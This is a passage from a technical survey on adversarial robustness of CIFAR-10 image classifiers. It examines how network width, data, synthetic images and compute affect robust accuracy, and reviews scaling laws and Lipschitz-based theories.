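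The ranking of two methods in the table also changes with network size. *Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* leads *Fixing Data Augmentation* by 0.31 points on WRN-28-10 but trails it by 0.85 points on WRN-70-16. This is the second such reversal on the leaderboard, after the two 2022 methods whose order changes between ResNet-18 and WRN-34-10. The cause may be training length rather than the method. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023) lists 800 epochs for *Fixing Data Augmentation* and only 400 for *Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, where an epoch is a pass through 50,000 images, whatever their origin. The longer schedule may suit the larger network better.

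Leaderboard entries cannot separate these explanations, because researchers were free to change the training settings along with the network. For example, Wang and colleagues' WRN-28-10 has 67.31% robust accuracy on the leaderboard and their WRN-70-16 has 70.69%, but the smaller network was trained on 20 million synthetic images and the larger one on 50 million. Their paper also reports 67.17% for a WRN-28-10 trained on 50 million images, which is 3.52 points below the larger network. But even these two networks were trained with different batch sizes and numbers of epochs, so the larger one received about 2.5 times as many parameter updates.

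The paper does contain one well-matched pair. With one million synthetic images, batches of 512 and 400 epochs for both networks, robust accuracy was 63.35% for the smaller network and 65.54% for the larger one, a gain of 2.19 points. Five runs of the smaller network had a standard deviation of 0.12 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the gain. Doubling both the batch size and the number of epochs on WRN-28-10 gained 0.61 points with the same number of synthetic images, more than a quarter of the gain from the larger network.

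### The gain with and without extra images

Without extra training images, a larger network can be only very slightly more robust. Huang trained four wide residual networks with a basic 100-epoch TRADES recipe and averaged three runs of each.

| Network | Parameters (millions) | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-10 | 36.5 | 84.62% | 51.66% |
| WRN-34-12 | 66.5 | 84.93% | 51.97% |
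| WRN-46-14 | 128 | 85.22% | 52.63% |
| WRN-70-16 | 267 | 85.51% | 52.80% |

Across the whole range of sizes, the gain is 1.14 points. The last doubling of parameters adds only 0.17, which is about the standard deviation between runs. The pattern is similar on CIFAR-100, where the gain from WRN-28-10 to WRN-70-16 was 0.86 points with Huang's basic recipe, while the gain in Wang and colleagues' matched pair with one million synthetic images was 3.04.

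These two studies differ in much more than their data, so they don't show that synthetic images caused the larger gain. In a more direct test, Gowal and colleagues (2020) trained twelve wide residual networks with plain adversarial training, both on CIFAR-10 alone and with 500,000 additional photographs from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of small pictures from the web. A CIFAR-10 classifier had chosen and labelled the photographs. The team trained two models for each setting and kept the one that did better on a separate validation set. The table gives robust accuracy without and with the photographs.

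| Depth | Width 10 | Width 15 | Width 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | 50.80% / 58.41% | 51.79% / 59.81% | 51.78% / 59.90% |
| 34 | 51.18% / 58.52% | 51.12% / 59.61% | 52.91% / 60.90% |
| 40 | 51.89% / 59.47% | 52.18% / 60.44% | 53.19% / 60.97% |
| 46 | 52.02% / 59.40% | 52.74% / 60.56% | 53.24% / 61.14% |

The largest network has about seven times as many parameters as the smallest and scored 2.44 points higher without the photographs and 2.73 points higher with them. Adding the photographs raised every network's score by 7.3 to 8.5 points. In this experiment, more data helped networks of all sizes almost equally and only slightly increased the benefit of size. Small differences in the table mean little, since ten runs of WRN-28-10 had a standard deviation of about a quarter of a point. Without the photographs, WRN-34-15 scored slightly below the smaller WRN-34-10.

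The gain of 2.44 points is also twice what Huang found over a similar range of network sizes, although neither study used extra images. The training recipes differ in loss function and training length, among other things, so the benefit of size depends on the recipe as well as on the data.

Changing the recipe can improve robustness as much as a large increase in network size. Gowal and colleagues tried weight averaging, which keeps a running average of the network's parameters during training and uses that average for testing. It added about 1.4 points to WRN-28-10 without extra images. Doubling the width, which quadruples the parameters, added 0.98. The researchers then combined weight averaging with TRADES and a smoother activation function. At equal network size, this recipe beat the best earlier results by 3.12 points without extra images and 3.27 with them. With the same recipe and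 no extra images, WRN-70-16 was only 0.32 points ahead of WRN-34-20.

### Why the training images limit the gain

Large networks need more training to make use of their capacity, but on a small dataset longer training leads to overfitting. When Gowal and colleagues doubled the training of WRN-28-10 from 200 to 400 epochs on CIFAR-10 alone, robust accuracy fell by 0.64 points. With the 500,000 photographs added, going from 400 to 800 epochs lowered it by 1.43 points. But Wang and colleagues got their best results after 2,000 or more epochs on tens of millions of synthetic images, and report that these images removed the overfitting.

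More images help only if they fit the classes well enough. In another 2020 experiment, WRN-28-10 had 57.29% robust accuracy with 200,000 additional photographs, 59.12% with 500,000 and 58.89% with a million. A classifier had ranked the photographs by how well they fitted the ten classes, so each larger set included less suitable ones. The choice of classifier also mattered, as robust accuracy was 58.41% with another set of 500,000 that a different classifier had chosen from the same collection.

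Yet the images do not have to look realistic. In the 2021 paper, Gowal and colleagues fitted a multivariate normal distribution to the pixel values of each class and drew a million images from it. These images were extremely blurry, but replacing 20% of each training batch with them raised the robust accuracy of a WRN-28-10 by 0.93 points. They propose that useful extra images must differ from the originals, whereas flips, crops and similar alterations stay too close to them.

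They also give a theoretical reason why image quality should matter less for larger networks. A network with limited capacity has to divide it between realistic and unrealistic images. Training on synthetic images can then match training on real ones if the labels are correct and both sets of images follow the same distribution. With unlimited capacity, the labels must still be correct, but the distributions no longer have to match. The generator only needs some chance of producing every realistic image, and must not produce images that mislead the classifier that labels them. Although these conditions are sufficient rather than necessary, and no actual network has unlimited capacity, they make it plausible that the best network size depends on the quality of the images as well as their number.

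### Robust accuracy as a function of compute

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts performance from quantities such as network size, data and compute. To fit scaling laws for robustness, Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023) trained 320 models on CIFAR-10 in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*. They varied the network (WRN-28-10, WRN-34-10, WRN-34-20 or WRN-70-16), the loss, the activation function, the number of attack steps and the length of training, both with and without one million synthetic images. Results depended heavily on the loss and on weight averaging when training used no synthetic images. Adding the images made those choices matter less and network size matter more.

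They then divided the range of training compute into 19 parts, took the most robust model in each and fitted the curve

$$\text{accuracy} = C \times \text{FLOPs}^{\alpha}.$$

FLOPs are floating-point operations, such as additions and multiplications. The fitted exponent $\alpha$ was only 0.01, so ten times the compute multiplies robust accuracy by $10^{0.01}\approx 1.023$, which raises a model at 60% to about 61.4%. Electricity use grew almost in proportion to compute, with an exponent of 0.95.

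This curve extrapolates poorly beyond the models it was fitted to. It implies that going from 60% to 70% requires about five million times the compute, or about 29,000 times if the exponent was 0.015 before rounding. But Wang and colleagues had passed 70% ten months earlier with a WRN-70-16, using 50 million synthetic images and five times as many epochs as the longest runs of Debenedetti and colleagues. The small exponent describes how much compute helps when the number of images is small and fixed.

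The best of the 320 models reached only 60.14%, partly because Debenedetti and colleagues could not reproduce an earlier result. They trained a WRN-70-16 with the 2021 recipe of Gowal and colleagues and one million synthetic images, and got 59.92% instead of the published 63.58%. They rewrote the training code from the published descriptions and checked it carefully, but did not find the cause. The gap is larger than any of the gains from WRN-28-10 to WRN-70-16 described above. Differences in implementation can therefore completely hide the effect of size when researchers compare networks from different papers. Debenedetti and colleagues also ran each setting only once on a single dataset of small images.

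### A law for size, samples and image quality

In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) separated the effects that a single compute figure combines. They trained eight wide residual networks, from WRN-28-4 with 6 million parameters to WRN-82-16 with 316 million. Three generators produced the synthetic images at seven levels of quality, and each training set contained 5 to 100 million of these images. With few exceptions, a network trained on each image only once, so every additional training step used new data.

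Bartoldson and colleagues measured image quality by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of synthetic and real images in the internal features of another network. Lower values are better, and zero means that the statistics match. Their seven sets of synthetic images had FIDs ranging from 35.54 to 1.65. They produced the worst sets by running a diffusion model for only a few steps.

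Their main formula predicts the TRADES loss on attacked test images from the number of parameters $N$, the number of training samples $D$ and the FID. With their fitted exponents, it is

$$L = E\,(1+\text{FID})^{0.16} + \frac{A}{N^{0.24}} + \frac{B\,(1+\text{FID})^{-0.28}}{D^{0.23}},$$

where $E=0.48$, $A=6.69$ and $B=9.89$. The first term is a floor that remains however large the network and the dataset become. The second is the loss due to limited size, and the third the loss due to limited data. Poorer images raise the floor and shrink the third term, so additional samples have less to gain.

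Bartoldson and colleagues obtained $E$, $A$, $B$ and the exponents of $N$ and $D$ from 40 runs with the best generator, and the two exponents for quality from three other sets of images. The formula then predicted the losses on two sets that they had not used for fitting. It did not fit the very worst images well, so they tried a more complicated version as well:

$$L = E' + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \left(\frac{B}{D} + (Q\cdot\text{FID})^{\kappa/\beta}\right)^{\beta}.$$

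Here $E'$ is again a floor that rises with the FID, and the other constants are refitted. As $D$ grows, $B/D$ approaches zero but the quality term beside it does not, so more samples from a poor generator eventually stop helping. This version fitted all seven sets at once.

### How to divide a compute budget

The formula can also give the best network size for a fixed amount of training compute. For these networks and a ten-step attack,

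$$\text{FLOPs} \approx 7822\,ND.$$

The usual rule for language models is $6ND$. The much larger constant has two causes. One is the attack. A training step with TRADES takes as much computation as 27 forward passes:

- 20 for the ten attack steps, each with a forward pass and a backward pass that computes only the gradient for the image;
- 1 for the prediction on the clean image, which the attack needs;
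- 2 for the loss, on the clean and the attacked image;
- 4 for the backward pass through both.

An ordinary training step takes 3 units of computation, so adversarial training takes nine times as much. Counting adversarial training as eleven equal pairs of forward and backward passes slightly overstates the computation, because a gradient for the image alone takes less work than a gradient for all the weights.

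The other cause is convolution, which in a wide residual network applies each weight at many positions in the image, about 145 on average. Each application takes two operations, a multiplication and an addition. Multiplying 27 by 2 and by 145 gives 7,830, almost exactly the constant that Bartoldson and colleagues measured.

With compute fixed, a larger network leaves room for fewer samples. The loss is lowest where a small percentage increase in $N$ lowers the second term of the formula by as much as the matching decrease in $D$ raises the third. This happens when

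$$0.24 \times (\text{loss from limited size}) = 0.23 \times (\text{loss from limited data}).$$

The two exponents are almost equal, so a well-chosen network loses about as much from its limited size as from its limited data. The optimal values grow as

$$N^* \propto \text{FLOPs}^{0.48}, \qquad D^* \propto \text{FLOPs}^{0.52}.$$

Ten times the compute should therefore go into roughly three times as many parameters and three times as many samples. Bartoldson and colleagues checked this by taking the best combination of network size and data at each level of compute directly from the training curves, without using a formula for the loss. For images with an FID of 1.76, the exponents were similar (0.56 for size and 0.43 for data). For the worst images, they were 0.73 and 0.27, so more of the additional compute should go into the network when images are poor.

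### WRN-82-8 against WRN-70-16

Wang and colleagues' WRN-70-16, the earlier record holder among plain wide residual networks, trained on 100 million samples (2,000 epochs of 50,000 images). According to the formula, the same compute should go to a much smaller network, WRN-82-8, and more data. The table shows the two terms for images with an FID of 1.65, calculated with the rounded constants above.

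| | WRN-70-16 | WRN-82-8 |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 267 million | 79 million |
| Samples at equal compute | 100 million | 338 million |
| Loss from limited size | 0.064 | 0.085 |
| Loss from limited data | 0.109 | 0.082 |
| Sum of the two | 0.172 | 0.167 |
| Measured robust accuracy | 70.69% | 71.59% |

WRN-70-16 was too large for its data, since limited data hurt its performance far more than limited size did. Data and size limits hurt WRN-82-8 almost equally. In practice, WRN-82-8 had 0.9 points more robust accuracy than WRN-70-16 and almost the same clean accuracy (93.11% against 93.25%), with less than a third of the parameters and less than a third of the computation per image.

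The formula accounts for only part of the difference, because a reduction of 0.005 in the loss corresponds to only about 0.4 points of accuracy. The newer model was also trained on images from better generators, with fewer repeats, and each figure comes from a single run. The result supports the advice to train a smaller network on more data, but it does not isolate how much following that advice helps.

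Before fitting the formula, Bartoldson and colleagues removed runs in which networks with fewer than 100 million parameters trained on more than 10 million good images, because the smallest networks did worse there than the formula predicted. Including these runs changed the constants only slightly. WRN-82-8 falls in the removed range, so its success is more impressive because it tests the formula outside the data used to fit it. However, the formula probably still overestimates the robustness of very small networks.

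Near the optimum, network size has little effect on the training compute needed to reach a given loss. A network half the size, trained on about 2.2 times as many samples, should reach the same loss with only about 10% more compute. The extra training may be worthwhile for a classifier that will be used heavily, because the smaller network takes half as much computation to run.

Bartoldson and colleagues also trained a larger network, WRN-94-16, which has 366 million parameters, using 500 million samples. It reached 73.71% robust accuracy, 2.1 points higher than WRN-82-8. By the compute rule, training it took about seven times as much compute as training either network in the table. The formula predicts a gain of about 2.5 points for that increase.

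Bartoldson and colleagues predict a gain of about three points at this level from ten times the compute, roughly twice what the curve of Debenedetti and colleagues gives for a model at 60%. The two studies are compatible, because Debenedetti and colleagues used at most one million synthetic images as they added compute, while Bartoldson and colleagues increased the data along with the network size. Both found that adding compute alone improves robustness slowly.

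### The predicted plateau

To turn losses into accuracies, Bartoldson and colleagues fitted a straight line to their models' results:

$$\text{robust accuracy} = 1.2575 - 0.7496\,L.$$

An infinitely large network trained on unlimited perfect images would still have a loss of $E=0.48$, which corresponds to about 90% robust accuracy. The more complicated formula gives a minimum loss of 0.52, or about 87% robust accuracy. These accuracies are for a 40-step PGD attack, and accuracy under AutoAttack is usually about one point lower.

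The 90% figure assumes images with an FID of zero, which no generator produces. At an FID of 1.76, which generators had reached by 2024, the floor is 0.56, and the same line gives about 84%. Both percentages are rough estimates because they extrapolate the line well beyond the accuracy of any trained model.

Even approaching the plateau would take an impractical amount of compute. Each tenfold increase in compute removes only about a quarter of the loss above the floor. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human performance, which they also put near 90%, would take about $10^{30}$ FLOPs, several hundred million times the compute used to train WRN-94-16.

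### Attacked images that people misclassify

A limit below 100% could mean that the formula is wrong, or that some attacked images no longer show their original class. To find out which, Bartoldson and colleagues examined the 2,629 test images on which AutoAttack fooled WRN-94-16. Three members of the research team and GPT-4, a general-purpose OpenAI model that accepts images, classified each attacked version and marked each answer as high or low confidence. The three people then classified the unmodified versions.

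The people's accuracy was about 25 percentage points lower on the attacked versions than on the originals. Assuming they would have classified the other 7,371 attacked images correctly, their average accuracy over the whole test set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted plateau.

Bartoldson and colleagues called an attacked image valid if at least two of the four raters named its original class, or if one rater did so with high confidence. By this rule, 1,902 images were valid and 727 were invalid. In 39% of the invalid images, the network and most of the raters chose the same wrong class. The attack had, for example, given an object the features of a bird or a deer. The other invalid images were too unclear to recognise. Without the invalid images, the robust accuracy of WRN-94-16 would be 79.49% instead of 73.71%.

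The study gives good reason to believe that a perturbation within the 8/255 budget sometimes changes what a CIFAR-10 image shows, contrary to the assumption behind the benchmark. The share of images affected is much less certain, because there were only three human raters, all from the team that proposed the limit, and a different rule for validity would give a different count. Nobody checked whether people recognise the 7,371 images that the network classified correctly.

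The figures also imply that the raters misclassified about 11% of the unmodified images in this difficult set, or nearly 300 images, compared with about 950 errors on the attacked versions. Part of the missing 10% may therefore come from images that were hard to recognise before any attack. This weakens the agreement between human accuracy and the predicted plateau. The plateau also varies between 87% and 90% depending on the formula.

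To get the corrected score of 79.49%, Bartoldson and colleagues looked for invalid images only among the network's errors, so removing them could only raise the score. Some of the images that the network classified correctly may be just as unclear to people. Which images are invalid also depends on the network under attack, because AutoAttack produces different changes for each model, so evaluating another network on the same terms would need a new study with human raters.

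### Later evidence

The plateau remains untested. In May 2026, two years after the paper, the RobustBench table still had no wide residual network trained at a larger scale.

Later studies of scale have mostly used different attacks or types of model. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compares many existing vision models and finds that a tenfold increase in parameters lowers the attack success rate by about 13 points. But this average covers random changes, masks and image corruptions, not worst-case changes within a small bound. The models also differ in how they were trained, so the result neither confirms nor contradicts the laws for CIFAR-10.

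*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) applies adversarial training to language models that detect spam. The compute needed to push the attack success rate below 10% grew more slowly than model size, with an exponent between 0.55 and 0.66. This result describes the compute needed to reach a fixed target, whereas the CIFAR-10 laws predict how much robustness a given amount of compute can achieve.

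## Why can a wider network be less stable and still more robust?

A wide network can change its prediction under attack more often than a narrow one and still classify more attacked images correctly. Many of the predictions a narrow network keeps under attack are wrong, so they don't add to its robust accuracy. This explains part of an apparent conflict in the literature, where wide networks score higher under attack but several analyses find that width makes a network's output more sensitive to its input. Most of the rest comes from theory about networks with random weights, which behave very differently from trained ones.

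### Perturbation stability

In *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2020) noticed the conflict in the training loss of TRADES. They trained WRN-34-1 and WRN-34-10 on CIFAR-10 with the same penalty weight, β = 6. The wide network had a lower loss on clean images but a higher penalty for predictions that change under attack.

To find the same two effects in the test results, they wrote the set of robust images as the overlap of two others:

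$$\mathcal{S}_{\text{robust}} = \mathcal{S}_{\text{correct}} \cap \mathcal{S}_{\text{stable}}.$$

The set $\mathcal{S}_{\text{correct}}$ contains the images that the network classifies correctly without an attack. The set $\mathcal{S}_{\text{stable}}$ contains the images whose predicted class stays the same under every change within the budget, whether that class is right or wrong. Perturbation stability is the share of all test images in $\mathcal{S}_{\text{stable}}$. Wu and colleagues estimated this share with 20 steps of PGD.

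A network can be highly stable without classifying well, since one that gives every image the same class is perfectly stable. Stability falls during training as the network learns to tell the classes apart. The table shows averages over three training runs of WRN-34 at three widths. The last column is stability minus robust accuracy, which is the share of images on which the network keeps a wrong answer.

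| Width factor | β | Clean accuracy | Stability | Robust accuracy | Stable but wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 76.26% | 69.33% | 47.81% | 21.52% |
| 5 | 6 | 84.44% | 68.27% | 54.45% | 13.82% |
| 10 | 6 | 84.90% | 67.25% | 54.18% | 13.07% |
| 1 | 18 | 70.13% | 74.63% | 47.02% | 27.61% |
| 5 | 18 | 79.97% | 73.77% | 55.43% | 18.34% |
| 10 | 18 | 82.21% | 72.04% | 56.43% | 15.61% |

At β = 6, stability is 2.1 percentage points lower at width 10 than at width 1. The share of images on which the network keeps a correct answer rises by 6.4 points, while the share on which it keeps a wrong answer falls by 8.5 points. The wider network is less stable entirely because it has fewer wrong answers to keep.

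PGD probably exaggerates this effect because it raises the loss on the correct label. If the network already misclassifies an image, PGD pushes the output further from the correct class, which is unlikely to change the predicted class. At width 1 and β = 6, about 91% of the misclassified images count as stable, but only 63% of the correctly classified ones do. A network that makes more mistakes therefore tends to get a higher stability score.

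Among correctly classified images alone, stability does not clearly fall with width for the TRADES networks (63%, 64% and 64% at widths 1, 5 and 10). With plain adversarial training, it falls from 62% at width 1 to 59% at width 10. Even this comparison is slightly biased against the wide network, which also classifies some harder images correctly, and those are likely to lie closer to a decision boundary. So the evidence that width itself makes predictions less stable is weaker than it appears from the overall stability figures.

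### A stronger penalty for wider networks

The penalty weight in TRADES was tuned on a ResNet-18, and researchers then used the same weight for WRN-34-10. Wu and colleagues found that the best weight rose with width. They tried six values from 6 to 21 at each width, and robust accuracy was highest at 9 for width 1, 12 for width 5 and 18 for width 10.

A wide network loses less clean accuracy when the penalty rises. Raising the penalty from 6 to 18 lowers the narrowest network's clean accuracy by 6.1 points and increases its stability by 5.3 points, while the widest network loses only 2.7 points of clean accuracy and gains 4.8 points of stability. This fits Mądry and colleagues' earlier finding that extra capacity mainly reduces the clean accuracy lost to adversarial training.

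The choice of penalty weight can change the ranking of networks. At β = 6, width 5 is slightly ahead of width 10, though the difference is within the variation between runs. With the best weight for each, width 10 leads by 0.8 points (56.43% against 55.61%). Studies that use the same penalty weight for networks of different sizes may therefore underestimate the benefit of size.

Wu and colleagues also tested the narrowest and widest networks with four attacks. These included C&W, a gradient attack that uses the gap between class scores as its loss, and FAB and Square Attack, which are also part of AutoAttack.

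| Attack | Width 1, β = 6 | Width 1, β = 18 | Width 10, β = 6 | Width 10, β = 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 47.92% | 46.92% | 54.23% | 56.29% |
| C&W | 44.95% | 43.48% | 54.02% | 54.57% |
| FAB | 44.31% | 43.00% | 52.68% | 54.06% |
| Square | 49.25% | 46.01% | 57.64% | 58.04% |

Under all four attacks, the stronger penalty helps the wide network and hurts the narrow one. But the improvement at width 10 is 2.06 points under PGD and only 0.40 to 1.38 points under the other attacks, so measuring with PGD alone overstates the gain.

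The same approach works for plain adversarial training if its loss is written as

$$L(x) + \beta\,\big[\max_{x'} L(x') - L(x)\big],$$

where $L(x)$ is the loss on the clean image and $x'$ an attacked version of it. Setting β to 1 gives the usual method. Raising it to 2 increased PGD accuracy at width 10 from 50.12% to 55.78%, but reduced it slightly at width 1, from 47.99% to 47.44%.

Searching for the best weight on a wide network takes a lot of compute, so Wu and colleagues also proposed width adjusted regularisation. It assumes that the best ratio of clean loss to penalty is about the same at every width. They tuned β on a very thin network, with width factor 0.5, and recorded this ratio, ζ. While training a wider network, they then corrected β after each image:

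$$\beta_t = \max\!\big(\beta_{t-1} + 0.1\,(\zeta - \ell_{\text{clean}}/\ell_{\text{penalty}}),\; 0\big).$$

β rises when the ratio of the clean loss $\ell_{\text{clean}}$ to the penalty $\ell_{\text{penalty}}$ drops below ζ. On WRN-34-10, β ended at 16.43 and PGD accuracy was 56.46%, almost the same as the 56.43% from the manual search. The procedure took 50 GPU hours instead of 192.

Under AutoAttack, the adjusted WRN-34-10 reached 54.73%, compared with 53.08% for the original TRADES model. Part of this gain may come from a different learning-rate schedule, which Wu and colleagues chose to prevent overfitting. The best penalty weight also depends on more than width. With adversarial weight perturbation, a method that perturbs the network's weights as well as the images, WRN-34-10 did best at a penalty weight of 12 rather than 18, and gained only 0.33 points over a weight of 6. A wide DenseNet,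 in which each layer passes its output to all later layers, also did best at 12, with a gain of 0.34 points under PGD. Retuning the penalty whenever the network changes makes sense, but 18 is not the best setting for every wide network.

### Sensitivity and the neural tangent kernel

Wu and colleagues explained the lower stability through the local Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast the loss can change near a given image. If this constant is $K$, changing the image by at most $\varepsilon$ can raise the loss by at most $\varepsilon K$, so a smaller $K$ lowers the maximum increase.

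To relate $K$ to width, they used the theory of neural tangent kernels. The kernel measures how similarly the network's outputs on two images respond to small changes in the weights. In an extremely wide network with suitable random starting weights, every weight moves very little during training, so the kernel stays almost constant and the network learns like a model that is linear in its weights. Theorists call this lazy training. Lazy training makes proofs possible, but it does not describe well how practical networks learn features.

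For a fully connected network with $H$ layers of width $m$, Wu and colleagues proved that

$$K = O(\sqrt{mH}).$$

This is an upper limit, so $K$ may grow more slowly than the square root of the width. The proof also requires the perturbation and the movement of the weights to be smaller than a constant divided by $H^6(\log m)^3$. With 34 layers, $H^6$ is about 1.5 billion, so the result covers only changes far smaller than those in any experiment on CIFAR-10.

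Their measurements are better evidence. During TRADES training they recorded the largest gradient of the loss that a ten-step attack encountered, and it was generally larger in wider networks. Even so, a larger gradient need not mean lower robustness. Suppose each class score changes by at most $K$ per unit of change in the image, and the highest score exceeds the next by a gap $g$. An attacker cannot change the prediction as long as

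$$2K\varepsilon < g.$$

A wider network can have a larger $K$ and still be more robust if its gaps grow by a larger factor than $K$ does. Multiplying all scores by ten, for example, makes $K$ and every gap ten times as large, so the condition stays the same.

### A bound for random weights

Huang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks*, derived another upper limit that appears to favour small networks. A layer that multiplies its input by a matrix can stretch it by at most the matrix's largest singular value, and the usual activation functions do not stretch it further. The Lipschitz constant of the whole network is therefore at most the product of these values. If the weights of layer $j$ are independent Gaussian numbers with standard deviation $\sigma_j$, random matrix theory limits the expected product to

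$$\prod_{j=1}^{n}\big(\sqrt{h_{j-1}}+\sqrt{h_j}\big)\,\sigma_j,$$

where $h_j$ is the width of layer $j$ and $n$ the number of layers. Huang and colleagues concluded that wider and deeper networks have a larger limit and so tend to be less robust.

The conclusion about width holds only if $\sigma_j$ stays fixed. When all layers have width $h$, each contributes a factor of $2\sqrt{h}\,\sigma$, so a tenfold increase in width multiplies the limit by about 3.2 per layer. But standard initialisations reduce the variance as the width grows. The initialisation that He and colleagues proposed for ReLU networks sets it to $2/h$, which gives

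$$2\sqrt{h}\cdot\sqrt{2/h} = 2\sqrt{2} \approx 2.83$$

per layer at any width. The growth with width cancels completely. The growth with depth remains, and for 34 such layers the limit is $2^{51}$, or about $2\times10^{15}$.

Huang and colleagues plotted the weights of a trained WRN-34-10 to support the Gaussian assumption. The plots show the shape of the distribution at one width, but not how its variance changes with width. Their version of the bound for convolutional layers also assumes that the entries of a large matrix are independent, although most are zero and the others repeat the same few filter weights.

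They also measured sensitivity directly in adversarially trained networks. For each test image, they divided the largest change in the scores that an attack produced by the size of the change in the image, then averaged the results. This average fell when they narrowed the last stage of the network but not when they narrowed the first, so a general rule about width cannot explain it.

### Sensitivity after training

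Sensitivity changes so much during training that its value at random initialisation is a poor guide to its value afterwards. In *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, Khromov and Singh (2023) followed fully connected networks with hidden layers of 256 and 65,536 units. They computed a lower limit on sensitivity from the steepest gradient on any training example. This limit grew 63-fold during training in the narrow network and 40-fold in the wide one.

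For a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the two limits were about 40 orders of magnitude apart by the end of training, and the upper one was already near $10^{27}$ before training. The true constant seems to lie much closer to the lower limit. In a two-dimensional example where Khromov and Singh could sample the whole input space densely, the lower limit was 136, the upper limit was 389, and the steepest gradient was 144. An upper limit this far above the true value can't be used to tell which of two networks is more sensitive.

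In trained networks, sensitivity can rise and then fall as width increases. Gamba, Azizpour and Björkman (2023), in *On the Lipschitz Constant of Deep Networks and Double Descent*, trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 with 1 to 64 channels in the first stage (64 is standard). The typical gradient at the training images increased until the network was just large enough to classify all of them correctly, then decreased. They found the same pattern in simpler convolutional networks and in transformers.

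These networks had no adversarial training, and Gamba and colleagues trained some of them with incorrect labels on up to 20% of the images. Still, the result suggests how the measurements of Wu and colleagues could be consistent with a benefit from width. Fitting attacked images takes more capacity than fitting clean ones, so the peak should come at a larger width under adversarial training. Widths 1 to 10 might then lie mostly on the rising side of the peak. Testing this would require adversarially training networks of increasing width, continuing well past the width at which they fit the attacked images.

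### Width, depth and initialisation

In *Robustness in deep learning*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2022) try to reconcile the opposing theories. They measure the average change in the output over random perturbations, whereas an attacker looks for the most damaging one. They call this measure "perturbation stability" too, but in their usage a larger value means a more sensitive network.

For fully connected networks under lazy training with the initialisation of He and colleagues, sensitivity is at most of the order of

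$$\sqrt{\frac{H^3 m}{d}}\;e^{-m/H^3} + \sqrt{\frac{o}{d}},$$

where $d$ is the number of inputs and $o$ the number of outputs. As the width $m$ grows, the square root dominates at first and the bound rises. The exponential then takes over, and the bound falls towards a constant. Taken literally, the peak is at $m = H^3/2$, which is 500 for ten layers but almost 20,000 for 34. In experiments on MNIST with 2 to 10 layers and widths from 16 to 16,384, measured sensitivity also rose and then fell.

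The effect of depth depends on the initialisation. With variance $2/m$, the bound increases with depth. With the older LeCun initialisation, which uses $1/m$, the bound is multiplied by $(\sqrt{2}/2)^{H-2}$ and decreases exponentially. Zhu and colleagues describe this as depth helping robustness, but ReLU halves the signal's energy at every layer under this initialisation, so the scores shrink along with their sensitivity. If the gaps between scores shrink at the same rate, the smallest input change that alters a prediction stays the same. Zhu and colleagues also note that such deep networks are hard to train.

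The analysis of training in which the weights move substantially covers only two-layer networks early in training. In that setting, width reduces sensitivity. Neither analysis includes adversarial training.

### The universal law of robustness

A different line of theory gives a lower limit on sensitivity, and this one falls as networks grow. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that a network with $p$ parameters that fits $n$ noisy examples in $d$ dimensions closely enough must have a Lipschitz constant of at least about

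$$\frac{\gamma}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}},$$

up to constants and logarithmic factors. Here $\sigma^2$ is the noise in the labels, and γ is how far the training error lies below that noise. To fit the examples smoothly, with a constant that does not grow with $n$ or $d$, a network needs roughly $nd$ parameters. Fitting them at all needs only about $n$.

The proof is a counting argument. If the examples have random labels of +1 or −1, a fixed function with Lipschitz constant $K$ matches all $n$ labels with probability at most about $e^{-nd/K^2}$, because in high dimensions the function is close to its average on almost all inputs. A family with $p$ parameters contains roughly $e^{p}$ distinguishable functions, ignoring logarithmic factors, so one of them is likely to fit only if $p$ is at least about $nd/K^2$. Solving for $K$ gives the law.

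CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images with 3,072 values each, so

$$nd = 50{,}000 \times 3{,}072 = 153.6\ \text{million}.$$

| Network | Parameters (millions) | √(nd/p) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 0.27 | 23.9 |
| ResNet-18 (adapted) | 11.2 | 3.7 |
| WRN-28-10 | 36.5 | 2.1 |
| WRN-34-10 | 46.2 | 1.8 |
| WRN-70-16 | 266.8 | 0.8 |

Only WRN-70-16 has more than $nd$ parameters. The last column leaves out unknown constants, so it can compare networks but does not give their actual Lipschitz constants. The law also depends on several assumptions:

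- The images follow a distribution with isoperimetry, or a mixture of a moderate number of such distributions. Isoperimetry means that every smooth function of the image stays close to its average, with deviations as rare as for a Gaussian.
- The labels contain noise, and the network fits the training data better than the noise should allow.
- The weights are not extremely large, and small changes in them cause only limited changes in the output.
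- The error is a squared error, and the Lipschitz constant uses the l-2 norm over the whole input space, not the l-infinity norm near the test images.

The effective dimension may also be far below 3,072, because photographs fill only a small part of the space of possible images. If it were 300, the threshold would be 15 million parameters, between the sizes of ResNet-18 and WRN-28-10. Bubeck and Sellke call their comparison with real data highly speculative. For MNIST they assumed an effective dimension between 15 and 150, which puts the threshold at one to ten million parameters. In the experiments of Mądry and colleagues, robust accuracy on MNIST jumped to about 90% at 200,000 parameters and reached about 95% at three million.

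The law is compatible with the upper limits for random or lazily trained networks, because the actual sensitivity can still rise or fall when the upper limit rises with width and the lower limit falls with size. The law also doesn't favour width in particular, since it depends on the total number of parameters. One version for deep networks replaces $p$ with $p$ times the depth, but the apparent advantage of depth almost disappears if the product of the layers' largest singular values stays moderate.

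The law also doesn't apply to networks that don't fit the noise. Bubeck and Sellke give early stopping as an example. Networks trained on tens of millions of synthetic images, each seen about once, probably don't fit the noise either, so the law cannot explain why the larger ones do better.

### Replies to the law

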